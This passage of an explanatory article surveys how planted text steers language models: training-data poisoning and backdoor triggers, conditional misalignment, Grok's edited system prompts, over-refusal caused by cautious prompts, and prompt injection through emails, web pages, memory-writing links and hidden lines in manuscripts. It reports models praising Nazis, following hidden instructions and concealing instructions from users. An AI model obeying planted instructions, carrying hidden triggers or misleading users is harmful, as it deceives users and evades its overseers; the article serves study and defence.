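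A developer who tested only the common injections would have concluded that Jev was safe. Screening for strange-looking text can also miss attacks, because *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that read like natural phrases.

### Training a model to react

Data poisoning means changing a model by placing documents in its training data. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, used it to make a model behave as if its context contained an instruction that wasn't there. They replaced 52 of the 52,000 example answers used to train Alpaca, an early open assistant, with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden. This raised the share of negative answers to new questions about him from 0% to 40%.

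With 520 such examples, the share reached 44.5%. Openly instructing the clean model to be negative produced a share of only 11%. The poisoned model's ratings on general questions only fell from 5.1 to 5.0 out of 10, so an ordinary quality test would not have revealed the problem. Yan and colleagues found that filtering the training examples by quality was an effective defence.

Here the topic itself triggers the slanted answers. A tester would find no suspicious line in the system prompt, and removing lines one by one would not shift the answers, because the baseline answers are already slanted.

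Fifty-two examples contain little text, but they made up 0.1% of Alpaca's training set. Many researchers assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data, which becomes impractical for models trained on much of the web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted documents taught the models to write gibberish after a particular phrase.

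For every size of model, 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest model trained on the standard amount of text. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. The clean text also presumably never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the reaction. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a finished assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

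These results show that a reaction can be planted with little effort, but it may not last. In a further test with a trigger that switches the model from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the reaction. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a reaction planted at the start survives later instruction and safety training.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives some evidence on that question for slanted opinions that need no trigger. The experiment added text favouring one of two entities to public discussions in the training data. When this text made up 0.1% of all tokens, a model with 65 million parameters preferred that entity 73.9% of the time, up from 55.3%. Instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in this model, but under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. These models are far smaller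 than commercial ones, and a preference between two well-known names may fade more easily than a reaction to a rare phrase, because clean text also mentions the names.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Training can also change a model's behaviour far beyond what its examples cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In one case, the bad behaviour appeared only when the prompt contained a cue from the training data.

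Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that common remedies can turn the general problem into this hidden kind. They mixed the bad examples with good ones, added good training afterwards, or changed the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looked acceptable. The resulting models passed the usual tests, but cues resembling the training data still brought out harmful answers:

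| Training | Cue | Harmful answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | A question about boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | A system prompt asking for the answer as a piece of Python | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 on the same mixture | The same system prompt | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
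| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | The same system prompt | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | A message presented as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |

None of the cues contains a harmful request, and a deployer could easily write one into a system prompt for practical reasons. But the size of the effect depends on the model. GPT-4o trained on the teaching examples gave harmful answers only 0.3% of the time when given the cue.

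A related remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a system prompt during training that makes the unwanted behaviour seem expected. The model should then associate the behaviour with that prompt and behave normally without it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 this way on a small set of answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. The training questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, which the test questions repeated. Most of the resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the one used in training.

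Other system prompts that shared only a few words with the original also produced high rates of the behaviour, and so did one that forbade it. A deployer therefore can't assume that a line forbidding a behaviour will reduce it. Rates for the same prompt ranged from 0% to 90% across training runs. A second inoculation prompt worked much better, because only very similar wording brought the persona back.

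### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accident of this kind in widely used models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it sounded overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time.

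With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy placed a system prompt in the context that asked for playful language and enthusiasm for knowledge. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so goblin mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

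That concentration could have been an ordinary effect of context, since a request for playful language might lead any model to mention goblins. OpenAI therefore examined the training. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system rewards some of a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to write similar ones. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin".

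OpenAI had applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, creature mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became examples for later training, and the model then used the words even more. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

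OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI could no longer easily remove the habit from the weights, so it added an instruction to the developer message of Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

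The evidence for the spread comes from tracking the two rates side by side. OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether it would still mention goblins. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the question under controlled conditions by training two small open models on four habits, including mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. They tested the resulting 120 models under other prompts as well.

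Some habits appeared only under the training prompt, while others appeared under every prompt. Before training, the researchers had measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their usual state. The further a prompt moved them, the more the habit learned under it tended to stay confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. The researchers attribute this to a default persona that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt, so that training close to it changes behaviour under all of them.

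If a model had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, the effect of a second round of training under another prompt spread almost completely. The gap between the rate of mentions under the training prompt and the average elsewhere shrank from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Zhao and colleagues limited unwanted spread by penalising changes to a reference persona during training. In a reinforcement learning test, this cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, without losing the gains in accuracy.

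### How an auditor can tell the difference

Suppose the kitchen shop's tests confirm that one line in its system prompt shifts advice on unrelated topics. The paired test shows that the line matters but not whether the effect comes from its ordinary meaning, a search or special training. A few further comparisons can narrow this down:

| Comparison | Ordinary effect of context | Phrase found by search | Trained reaction |
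|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the line but keep its meaning | The shift mostly remains | The shift usually shrinks or disappears | It disappears for an exact trigger and remains for a broad cue, such as a topic |
| Reverse the line's meaning | The shift reverses or disappears | Hard to predict | The shift may remain |
| Test the same model from before the suspected training | A similar shift appears | The shift may appear | The shift is absent or much weaker |
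| Remove the line | Answers return to normal | Answers return to normal | The habit may persist in other contexts |

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself gives the strongest evidence that training gave a phrase its power. Dubiński and colleagues tested harmless system prompts, such as one asking for honesty, on a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt. The harmless prompts brought out harmful answers in this model but not in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code, so the insecure examples must have contributed. Comparing models from different companies gives weaker evidence, because even ordinary persona descriptions have different effects in different model families.

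Rewording a phrase is an easier test, but its results are also easier to misread. Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling their language-switching trigger rarely set off the reaction. Such sensitivity to exact wording suggests a planted trigger, but phrases found by search can show it too. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words of the phrases they had found, the success rate usually dropped sharply. Broad cues such as fishing still work after rewording, as an ordinary effect would.

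If the model reacts to a topic, as in the experiment by Yan and colleagues, an auditor has no line to reword. The auditor can instead ask the same kinds of questions about comparable topics, such as other politicians, and compare the answers with those of an earlier version of the model. A difference between topics is not enough evidence by itself, because clean models also treat some topics more negatively than others.

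With access to both versions, an auditor can also search without starting from a suspect phrase. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs a model and its earlier version on ordinary web text and lists the tokens whose scores the training raised most often. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking gives higher scores to cake-related words. Without hints about what to look for, the method pointed to more than a third of the biases planted in models, but it missed most of them. It also needs the token scores of both versions, which companies often don't provide for commercial models.

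Access to the weights allows a more direct test. Zhao and colleagues replaced a trained model's activations at selected tokens with those of the untrained version. Replacing them at the prompt's own tokens removed more of the behaviour when the habit was tied to one prompt, while replacing them at the tokens that open the assistant's reply removed more when the habit had spread. Searching the activations for signs of the expected behaviour is less reliable. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose developers planted a harmless Latin trigger that switches its output from English to French. The trigger's signal passed through the middle layers in a form that a detector looking for signs of a language would miss.

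The shop can only use its commercial model over the internet, so it can reword the line, reverse it and try other models, but it probably can't get the version from before the suspected training. It can still delete the line and check whether the unwanted advice stops. If similar advice keeps appearing under other prompts, the shop has to report it to the model's developer, who can inspect the rewards and the training data as OpenAI did.

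## Standing instructions written by deployers and prompt sellers

An edit to the system prompt affects every conversation that starts after it, while a web page affects only the conversations in which a model reads it, and a stored memory usually affects only one user's conversations. Making the edit takes no more skill than writing a sentence, and users normally can't see the change.

Often nobody sees the whole prompt. The model's developer writes one layer of instructions, the deployer adds another, and companies in between may add more. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that each company sees only its own layer. If the model starts treating some users worse, no company can tell from its own text which layer is responsible. Asking the model is unreliable, because some developers instruct their models to keep the prompt secret, and a model can invent instructions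 it never received.

### The changes to Grok in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X. In February 2025, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said that an employee had changed the system prompt without asking anyone. He told critics that xAI reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out, and that this showed the value of "keeping the prompts open", as Fortune (2025) reported.

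On 14 May, Grok spent several hours making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* is one of the early records of these replies. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but it did not disclose the wording or who wrote it. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, Grok described an instruction to present the claim as real even when the question was unrelated. A chatbot's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but if there was such an instruction, Grok could have produced the unrelated replies just by following it, without inferring a persona.

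xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised further checks on edits by employees, because the person responsible had got around the existing review, and a team to watch for incidents day and night. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists these measures.

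In early July, xAI itself added two lines to the published prompt, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok soon afterwards told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

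Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, connected these posts with the new lines, but xAI blamed a set of old instructions. It said that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had restored them, and that they stayed active for 16 hours until xAI disabled the bot on X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Willison (2026) notes that one of the old instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That line did not appear in the history of the published prompts.

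The prompt was probably not the only cause. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, argued that a small change to the system prompt could not push other companies' models into racism. Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem by changing the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). This fits the latent-concept account, in which a phrase can only steer a model toward kinds of text it has already learned.

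### What the successive prompts did to political answers

The New York Times measured the less dramatic effects. Its reporters used xAI's programming interface to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions with different system prompts that xAI had used in 2025. If the underlying model stayed the same, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the prompt.

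By 11 July, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). With at least 21 answers moving right and about 14 moving left, much of the change would have cancelled out in an average over all 41 questions.

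When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose with the May prompt but named the left with the prompt of 6 July. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* also reports that a version sold to businesses, which didn't have these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. xAI withdrew the line about politically incorrect claims after the Hitler posts and restored it on 15 July.

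Companies also use system prompts to correct habits that a model acquired in training, as OpenAI did in 2026 with its instruction against goblins. Similarly, xAI added a line asking for independent analysis in July 2025, after users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should align itself with the company, so in this case the posts it found steered its answers.

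### Side effects of ordinary instructions

Most deployers write prompts very different from Grok's, asking a model to be careful, answer directly or cover certain facts. Several experiments have measured what else these requests change.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, wrote 72 system prompts. These covered eight priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification, at three levels of clarity and in three wordings each. Ten open models received 850 harmful and harmless requests under every prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth then separated two reasons why a model might refuse more often. With $H$ for the share of harmful requests refused, $F$ for the share of harmless requests refused, and $z$ for the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve:

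$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A higher $d'$ means the model's refusals better separate harmful from harmless requests, and a lower $c$ means it refuses both kinds more readily. After accounting for the other factors, the priority stated in the prompt explained 29% of the remaining variance in $c$ but only 8% in $d'$. Clearer instructions made models refuse more readily but did not significantly affect $d'$.

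The average $c$ was 0.553 with prompts that prioritised answering and 0.302 with prompts that prioritised refusing. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.37, which is about the average, the formulas translate this into the following rates:

| Priority in the system prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | 74% | 4.1% |
| Refusing | 81% | 6.9% |

The cautious prompt stops more harmful requests and also turns away more people with legitimate ones. (Many of the harmless requests in the test were chosen because they look dangerous, so an ordinary shop would see fewer mistaken refusals.)

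All 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused more readily with the refusing prompts. But the three commercial models received only 28 to 30 requests because of the cost, so their individual figures are rough. The scoring also affects $d'$, because a model that answers a harmful request with a clarifying question counts as not refusing, even if it gives no help. A small Llama model sorted most of the responses, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on 69% of 105 responses from the commercial models.

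The prompts changed behaviour less than their writers might expect. Asking for clarification raised the share of clarifying replies from 32% to 47%, and asking for refusals raised the share of refusals from 16% to 21%.

### A corrective prompt for health advice

A system prompt can also reduce bias. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models four questions about giving up smoking. Each question came from twelve invented users, from a 16-year-old pupil to a retired pharmacist. For each case, they collected five answers with a corrective system prompt and five without, 2,880 in all. The prompt listed core facts that every user should receive where relevant, including the names of approved medicines, but did not dictate the tone. A program counted how many of seven kinds of fact each answer contained.

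| Model | Facts, without and with the prompt | Words per answer | Gap between age groups in mentions of prescription medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.10 → 4.66 | 194 → 248 | 32 → 7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.71 → 5.08 | 199 → 350 | 48 → 2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.01 → 5.14 | 1,117 → 456 | 43 → 2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.41 → 5.77 | 1,123 → 597 | 60 → 10 points |
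| GPT-5.5 | 4.86 → 6.05 | 453 → 347 | 67 → 5 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.14 → 5.53 | 622 → 296 | 45 → 10 points |

The fact counts leave out a question about pregnancy, for which the prompt made an exception. The gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash is too small to distinguish from chance.

The gap between age groups narrowed in every model, but Grok 4.3 gave fewer facts per answer than before. Most of that loss was intended. The prompt ruled out methods without good evidence, and the share of Grok's answers that mentioned stopping "cold turkey", which counted as a fact, fell from 56% to 4%. That accounts for about 0.5 of the 0.6 facts lost per answer. But mentions of health risks also fell, from 83% to 63%, although the prompt included an instruction to mention them. Yousefi and colleagues suspect that Grok shortened its answers too much.

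Smaller gaps are not always better here, because US guidance doesn't recommend prescription medicines for teenagers who want to quit. The program counted a medicine as mentioned whether the answer recommended it or advised against it. A deployer who copies this prompt would need to write different guidance for minors and test it on its own model.

### Where information about the user appears

Deployers increasingly put facts about the user into the system prompt, so Neumann and colleagues tested whether placing them there or in the user's message changes a model's answers. They identified the user as a member of one of 50 groups, such as Christians or socialists, in one of the two places. Six models from 2024 then described all 50 groups to this user, and another program scored how negative each description was. The researchers measured bias for each described group as the difference between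 its most and least negative scores across the 50 possible users.

Naming the user's group in the system prompt raised the average by 0.34 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.13 in GPT-4o, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. It made no difference in GPT-4o mini. Claude accused centrists of defending economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, and of lacking courage when it identified the user as a nationalist. When the same users introduced themselves in their own messages, Claude gave both nearly the same neutral description of centrists.

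However, the two conditions differed in wording as well as position. The system prompt named the group and asked the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity, as in "I am a socialist". Some of the effect may come from that extra request. To isolate the effect of position, a tester would have to test the same sentence in each position.

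The groups also affected decisions. The models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. In five of the six models, the rankings differed more from the baseline when the system prompt named the user's group. A shop that stores its customers' age or religion in the system prompt could therefore change the advice they get on subjects where neither is relevant.

### Ready-made prompts

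People who sell or give away prompts can also supply steering text, as can services that users pay to improve their prompts. In 2024 experiments by Lin and colleagues, a program tried combinations of synonyms on small open models and kept the one most likely to make the reply begin with a particular brand's name.

The 78-point rise in mentions was an extreme case, and the average rise for brands was about 1 point. Choosing between natural paraphrases had a larger average effect. Across the four models, replies mentioned a given brand an average of 7 to 19 points more often with the most favourable paraphrase of a shopping question than with the least favourable. A supplier could therefore write several honest-looking versions and publish the one that suits an advertiser.

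To find out whether people would notice, the researchers showed 845 participants one prompt and one reply each. They used six pairs of original and altered prompts, chosen from those with large effects. Participants' ratings of the two versions were equivalent on 42 of 48 comparisons, which covered qualities such as clarity and satisfaction. In four of the six product categories, significantly more people chose the promoted brand after the altered prompt. For parcel delivery, the share rose from 11% to 41%. The laptop prompt had no significant effect on people's choice.

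Some rewordings also worked on a commercial model. One raised mentions of the petrol brand Shell from 10% to 57% in the small Gemma model used for the search, and from 42% to 90% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. For most pairs of models, though, a rewording's success in one was a poor predictor of its success in the other. Zhou and colleagues later found similar limits for persona descriptions. Sellers, and anyone checking them, would therefore have to test a prompt on the model the buyers use.

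Lin and colleagues recommend warning users about prompts from unknown sources and regularly testing the companies that supply them. A warning alone doesn't help users much, because they can't detect the bias from a prompt's wording.

### Shaping a product and misleading its users

Deployers have good reasons to write system prompts. The kitchen shop wants its assistant to keep to kitchen goods and be brief, and few customers would object if they knew. Customers would probably object, though, to an instruction to favour the Tarn because the shop earns more on it. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing system prompts on users' behalf, points out that users can't tell whether a company has asked its model to be truthful, to withhold information or to keep them talking for as long as possible.

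Companies that keep their prompts confidential cite security and intellectual property. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views, treats both as legitimate concerns to balance against openness. They are stronger reasons to hide a prompt's exact wording than to hide its purpose. For example, a shop could tell customers that its assistant favours certain brands without giving competitors a prompt to copy.

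The political instructions to Grok raise the same issue. A company may offer an openly conservative or progressive chatbot, and users can choose it for that reason. But xAI advertised Grok as politically neutral, and the line about biased media in its instructions ended with "No need to repeat this to the user." After Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk himself promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his concerns (WUSF, 2025).

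Some governments have begun to require or encourage disclosure of prompts in certain settings, according to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), but most providers of large models still keep theirs secret.

### What publication and review leave unseen

Publishing the prompt lets outsiders find instructions like the one about biased media, but only if the published text matches the text in use. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and the lines it blamed for the July posts had never appeared there. Willison proposed publishing each new version automatically when it goes into use. That would still miss text that other software adds later, unless the company publishes the complete context the model receives.

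A company can also publish one prompt and leave out others. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had accidentally exposed the prompts for several personas, including one told to convince users of conspiracy theories. In July 2026, xAI released the code of its programming tool Grok Build after users found that the tool had uploaded their files. The release included the main system prompt and another for the helper agents that the tool starts. Only the helpers' prompt contained an instruction not to reveal it.

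A change log also shows how a prompt has changed. Anthropic's archive of the prompts for its Claude chat products goes back to 2024, and Willison (2026) turned it into a record that lets readers compare versions line by line. In April 2026 he called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products, although xAI had begun posting Grok's the year before. An archive updated mainly when a new model comes out can miss an edit that lasts a few hours, like the one in May 2025. The Grok Build release had no history because xAI published the code as a single finished version.

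Old prompts are also useful for testing. The New York Times could compare Grok's answers over time only because it had the earlier prompts and could run them on the model. It had to run them because a reader can't tell from a request for well-substantiated claims which of 41 answers will move left and which right.

Review by a second person should stop an employee from acting alone, as one did in February. In May, someone got around the review. In July, a change to the surrounding code brought back the old instructions. A reviewer who checked only the prompt file would have missed it. The reviewer therefore needs to see the full text that reaches the model and the results of a paired test on unrelated topics.

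Internal review does not protect against a change that the company's leadership wants, such as the line about politically incorrect claims. Outsiders can check for such changes if they have the prompt and access to the same model. For the kitchen shop's customers, who have neither, *AISPA* proposes that auditors certify prompts that meet a common standard and report on those that fail. Each certificate would cover only the version the auditor saw, so the shop would need a new one after every edit.

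## Text that outsiders plant in web pages, links and memories

The maker of the Tarn can't edit the kitchen shop's system prompt. To influence the shop's assistant, it has to put text somewhere the assistant will read it. The place it chooses determines how many people the text reaches and for how long:

| Where the text is | Whom it reaches | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| An email, CV or manuscript | The person who asks an assistant to read it | Usually one conversation |
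| A web page | Everyone whose assistant retrieves the page | Until the page changes or searches stop returning it |
| An assistant's memory | One user | Every later conversation that includes the memory, until someone deletes it |

These routes can combine, because a page or an email can also contain an instruction to save something to memory.

### Emails and documents that a model reads once

An email reaches few people, but the sender can tailor it to them. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing email aimed at both the recipient and their AI assistant. It looked like an internal message with a password-protected attachment, but hidden text could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. In another example, hidden text in an invoice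 told the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details. The assistant doesn't need access to any money, because the employee who trusts the summary makes the payment. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, tested hidden text on an email summariser in a laboratory. The text took over the summary every time. The summariser had no safeguards, so a commercial assistant with filters could do better.

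### Instructions already on the web

A web page can affect many more people. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang surveyed 1.2 billion web addresses, which gives the best estimate of how many pages already contain instructions for models. Most of the addresses came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In about half of its October 2025 edition, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. The rest of the 15,387 confirmed cases came from two search engines for internet-connected servers. The true number is higher, because the survey looked only for known phrases and would have missed most injections in other languages.

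People reuse wordings, and 54 of the 363 templates account for 95% of the injections. The most common template, with 3,504 cases, is an instruction for the model to return random numbers. Website operators wrote 81% of the injections in Common Crawl, contributors such as job advertisers wrote another 18%, and about 2% came from comments and forum posts.

Most of this text isn't meant to change anyone's opinion. More than half of the injections try to spoil the model's output, often to punish software that copies the site. Others forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, or try to expose bots by asking any AI to include a particular word in its reply. Only 1,521, about a tenth, aim to improve somebody's reputation. These include 1,040 that promote content or products, 502 that demand a positive review and 542 that demand to be cited as a source, the last group on just two hosts.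 (An injection can have several aims.)

Injections can stay on a page for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages and found an injection on 93% of those archived three months earlier and 66% of those archived a year earlier. But they only checked pages that still had an injection in October 2025, which leaves out every page whose owner had already removed one. Injections looked less durable when the researchers followed them forward. About 34% of those in ordinary page elements had disappeared by January 2026, although some sites may have shown the researchers' automated browser a different version of the page.

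Google published its own survey of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for phrases typical of injections, had its Gemini model judge their intent, and then checked the results by hand. It found pranks, requests to add context to summaries, advertising, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. One advertising prompt seemed to come from an automated tool for search engine optimisation (SEO), which aims to make websites rank higher in search results. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute number, so the rise could be a few pages or thousands.

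In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten injected prompts that the security company Forcepoint reported from live websites. Several were aimed at agents that can take actions, including one with complete instructions for a $5,000 payment. Two were closer to steering an assistant's answers. One told assistants to send users to a particular website, and the other, hidden in a page's footer, told them to credit the site's author and suggest hiring him as a consultant. Because the ten examples were selected, they can't be used to estimate how common such prompts are.

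Sewani takes repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition but no evidence of coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Website owners can copy a well-known phrase from one another, so repetition alone is weak evidence of a common organiser.

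### How often models obey these instructions

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They picked 100 different injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML (the page's code), the server's raw response, and a snapshot describing the displayed page and its structure. The researchers read all 5,200 replies.

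| Form of the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed to produce a usable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. In plain text, a hidden instruction looks like any other sentence, while the other forms preserve signs that the page's author hid it. This suggests that keeping a page's structure could be a defence. The low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading because these inputs were often too long for a model to process. Excluding the failed runs raises the HTML rate to about 1.4%. Snapshots rarely caused failures and still had a rate of only 1.1%, so they are better evidence that structure helps.

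The commercial models warned the user about the injection in 25% of their replies, and the small ones did so in 5%. In six cases, a model pointed out the instruction and followed it anyway.

The 3.9% figure is an average over 1,300 combinations of injection, model and page form, each of which the researchers ran once. It is not the chance that any given page succeeds on any given visit, because some combinations might work nearly every time and most of the others never. A website owner who has found wording that works on a popular assistant could reach almost everyone who uses it to read the page.

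The researchers also counted an injection as effective only if the model followed it instead of summarising the page, so they would have missed subtler steering, such as a promotional sentence that made the summary slightly more favourable.

### Links that write to an assistant's memory

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using links to plant text in assistants' memories. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Some companies had added to the request for a summary an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. If the assistant complies, the saved text becomes part of the context of later conversations.

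Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the prompts were instructions to trust a source, but the most aggressive were meant to store whole passages of advertising, with product features and selling points. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate such buttons and are advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

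This route has an advantage over hidden text on a page, which reaches the model as outside material. Developers train models to give such material less authority than the user's requests. A prompt from a link appears in the box where the user types, so the model has little to distinguish it from one the user wrote. Once the assistant has saved the note, it treats the note as the user's own preference.

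A request to trust a source can also affect more answers than a request to recommend a product. If someone buys a kettle every ten years, the maker of the Tarn has few chances to profit from a memory about kettles. But if a financial website gets an assistant to remember it as the best source on investments, that memory is relevant to every question about money. Microsoft adds that many of these websites have comment sections, and that an assistant which trusts the site may also trust strangers' comments there.

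Microsoft counted only attempts and did not say how many people had clicked the links or how many memories the assistants had saved. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. The figure of 50 covers only links in emails, though the same buttons appear on public websites.

Microsoft also did not measure how much a saved note changes later recommendations. Its example of a financial executive who signs a large contract on a compromised assistant's advice is hypothetical. Comparing the assistant's recommendations with and without the note in its memory would measure the effect. Unlike most steering text, a memory is usually visible to users, who can delete it in the assistant's settings. Few people are likely to look unless an answer makes them suspicious.

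### Hidden verdicts in scientific papers

The surveys of the web found instructions that mostly fail. Tests with text written for a specific task often have very different results, and peer review has become the most common setting for these tests. In 2025, journalists found invisible instructions to give a positive assessment in preprints, which are papers that scientists publish before review. Reviewers who paste such a paper into a chatbot also put the instruction into the chatbot's context.

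In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether a journal should accept each of 180 medical manuscripts. They then added a hidden sentence to each file, in white text between the abstract and the introduction, asking for the opposite of the model's first recommendation. The models reversed 608 of 720 recommendations, or 84%. In a third round, the researchers told the models to disregard and report any recommendation inside the manuscript. The models still reversed their first recommendation in 553 cases, or 77%.

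| Model | Reversed | Reversed despite the warning | Noticed the hidden text after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

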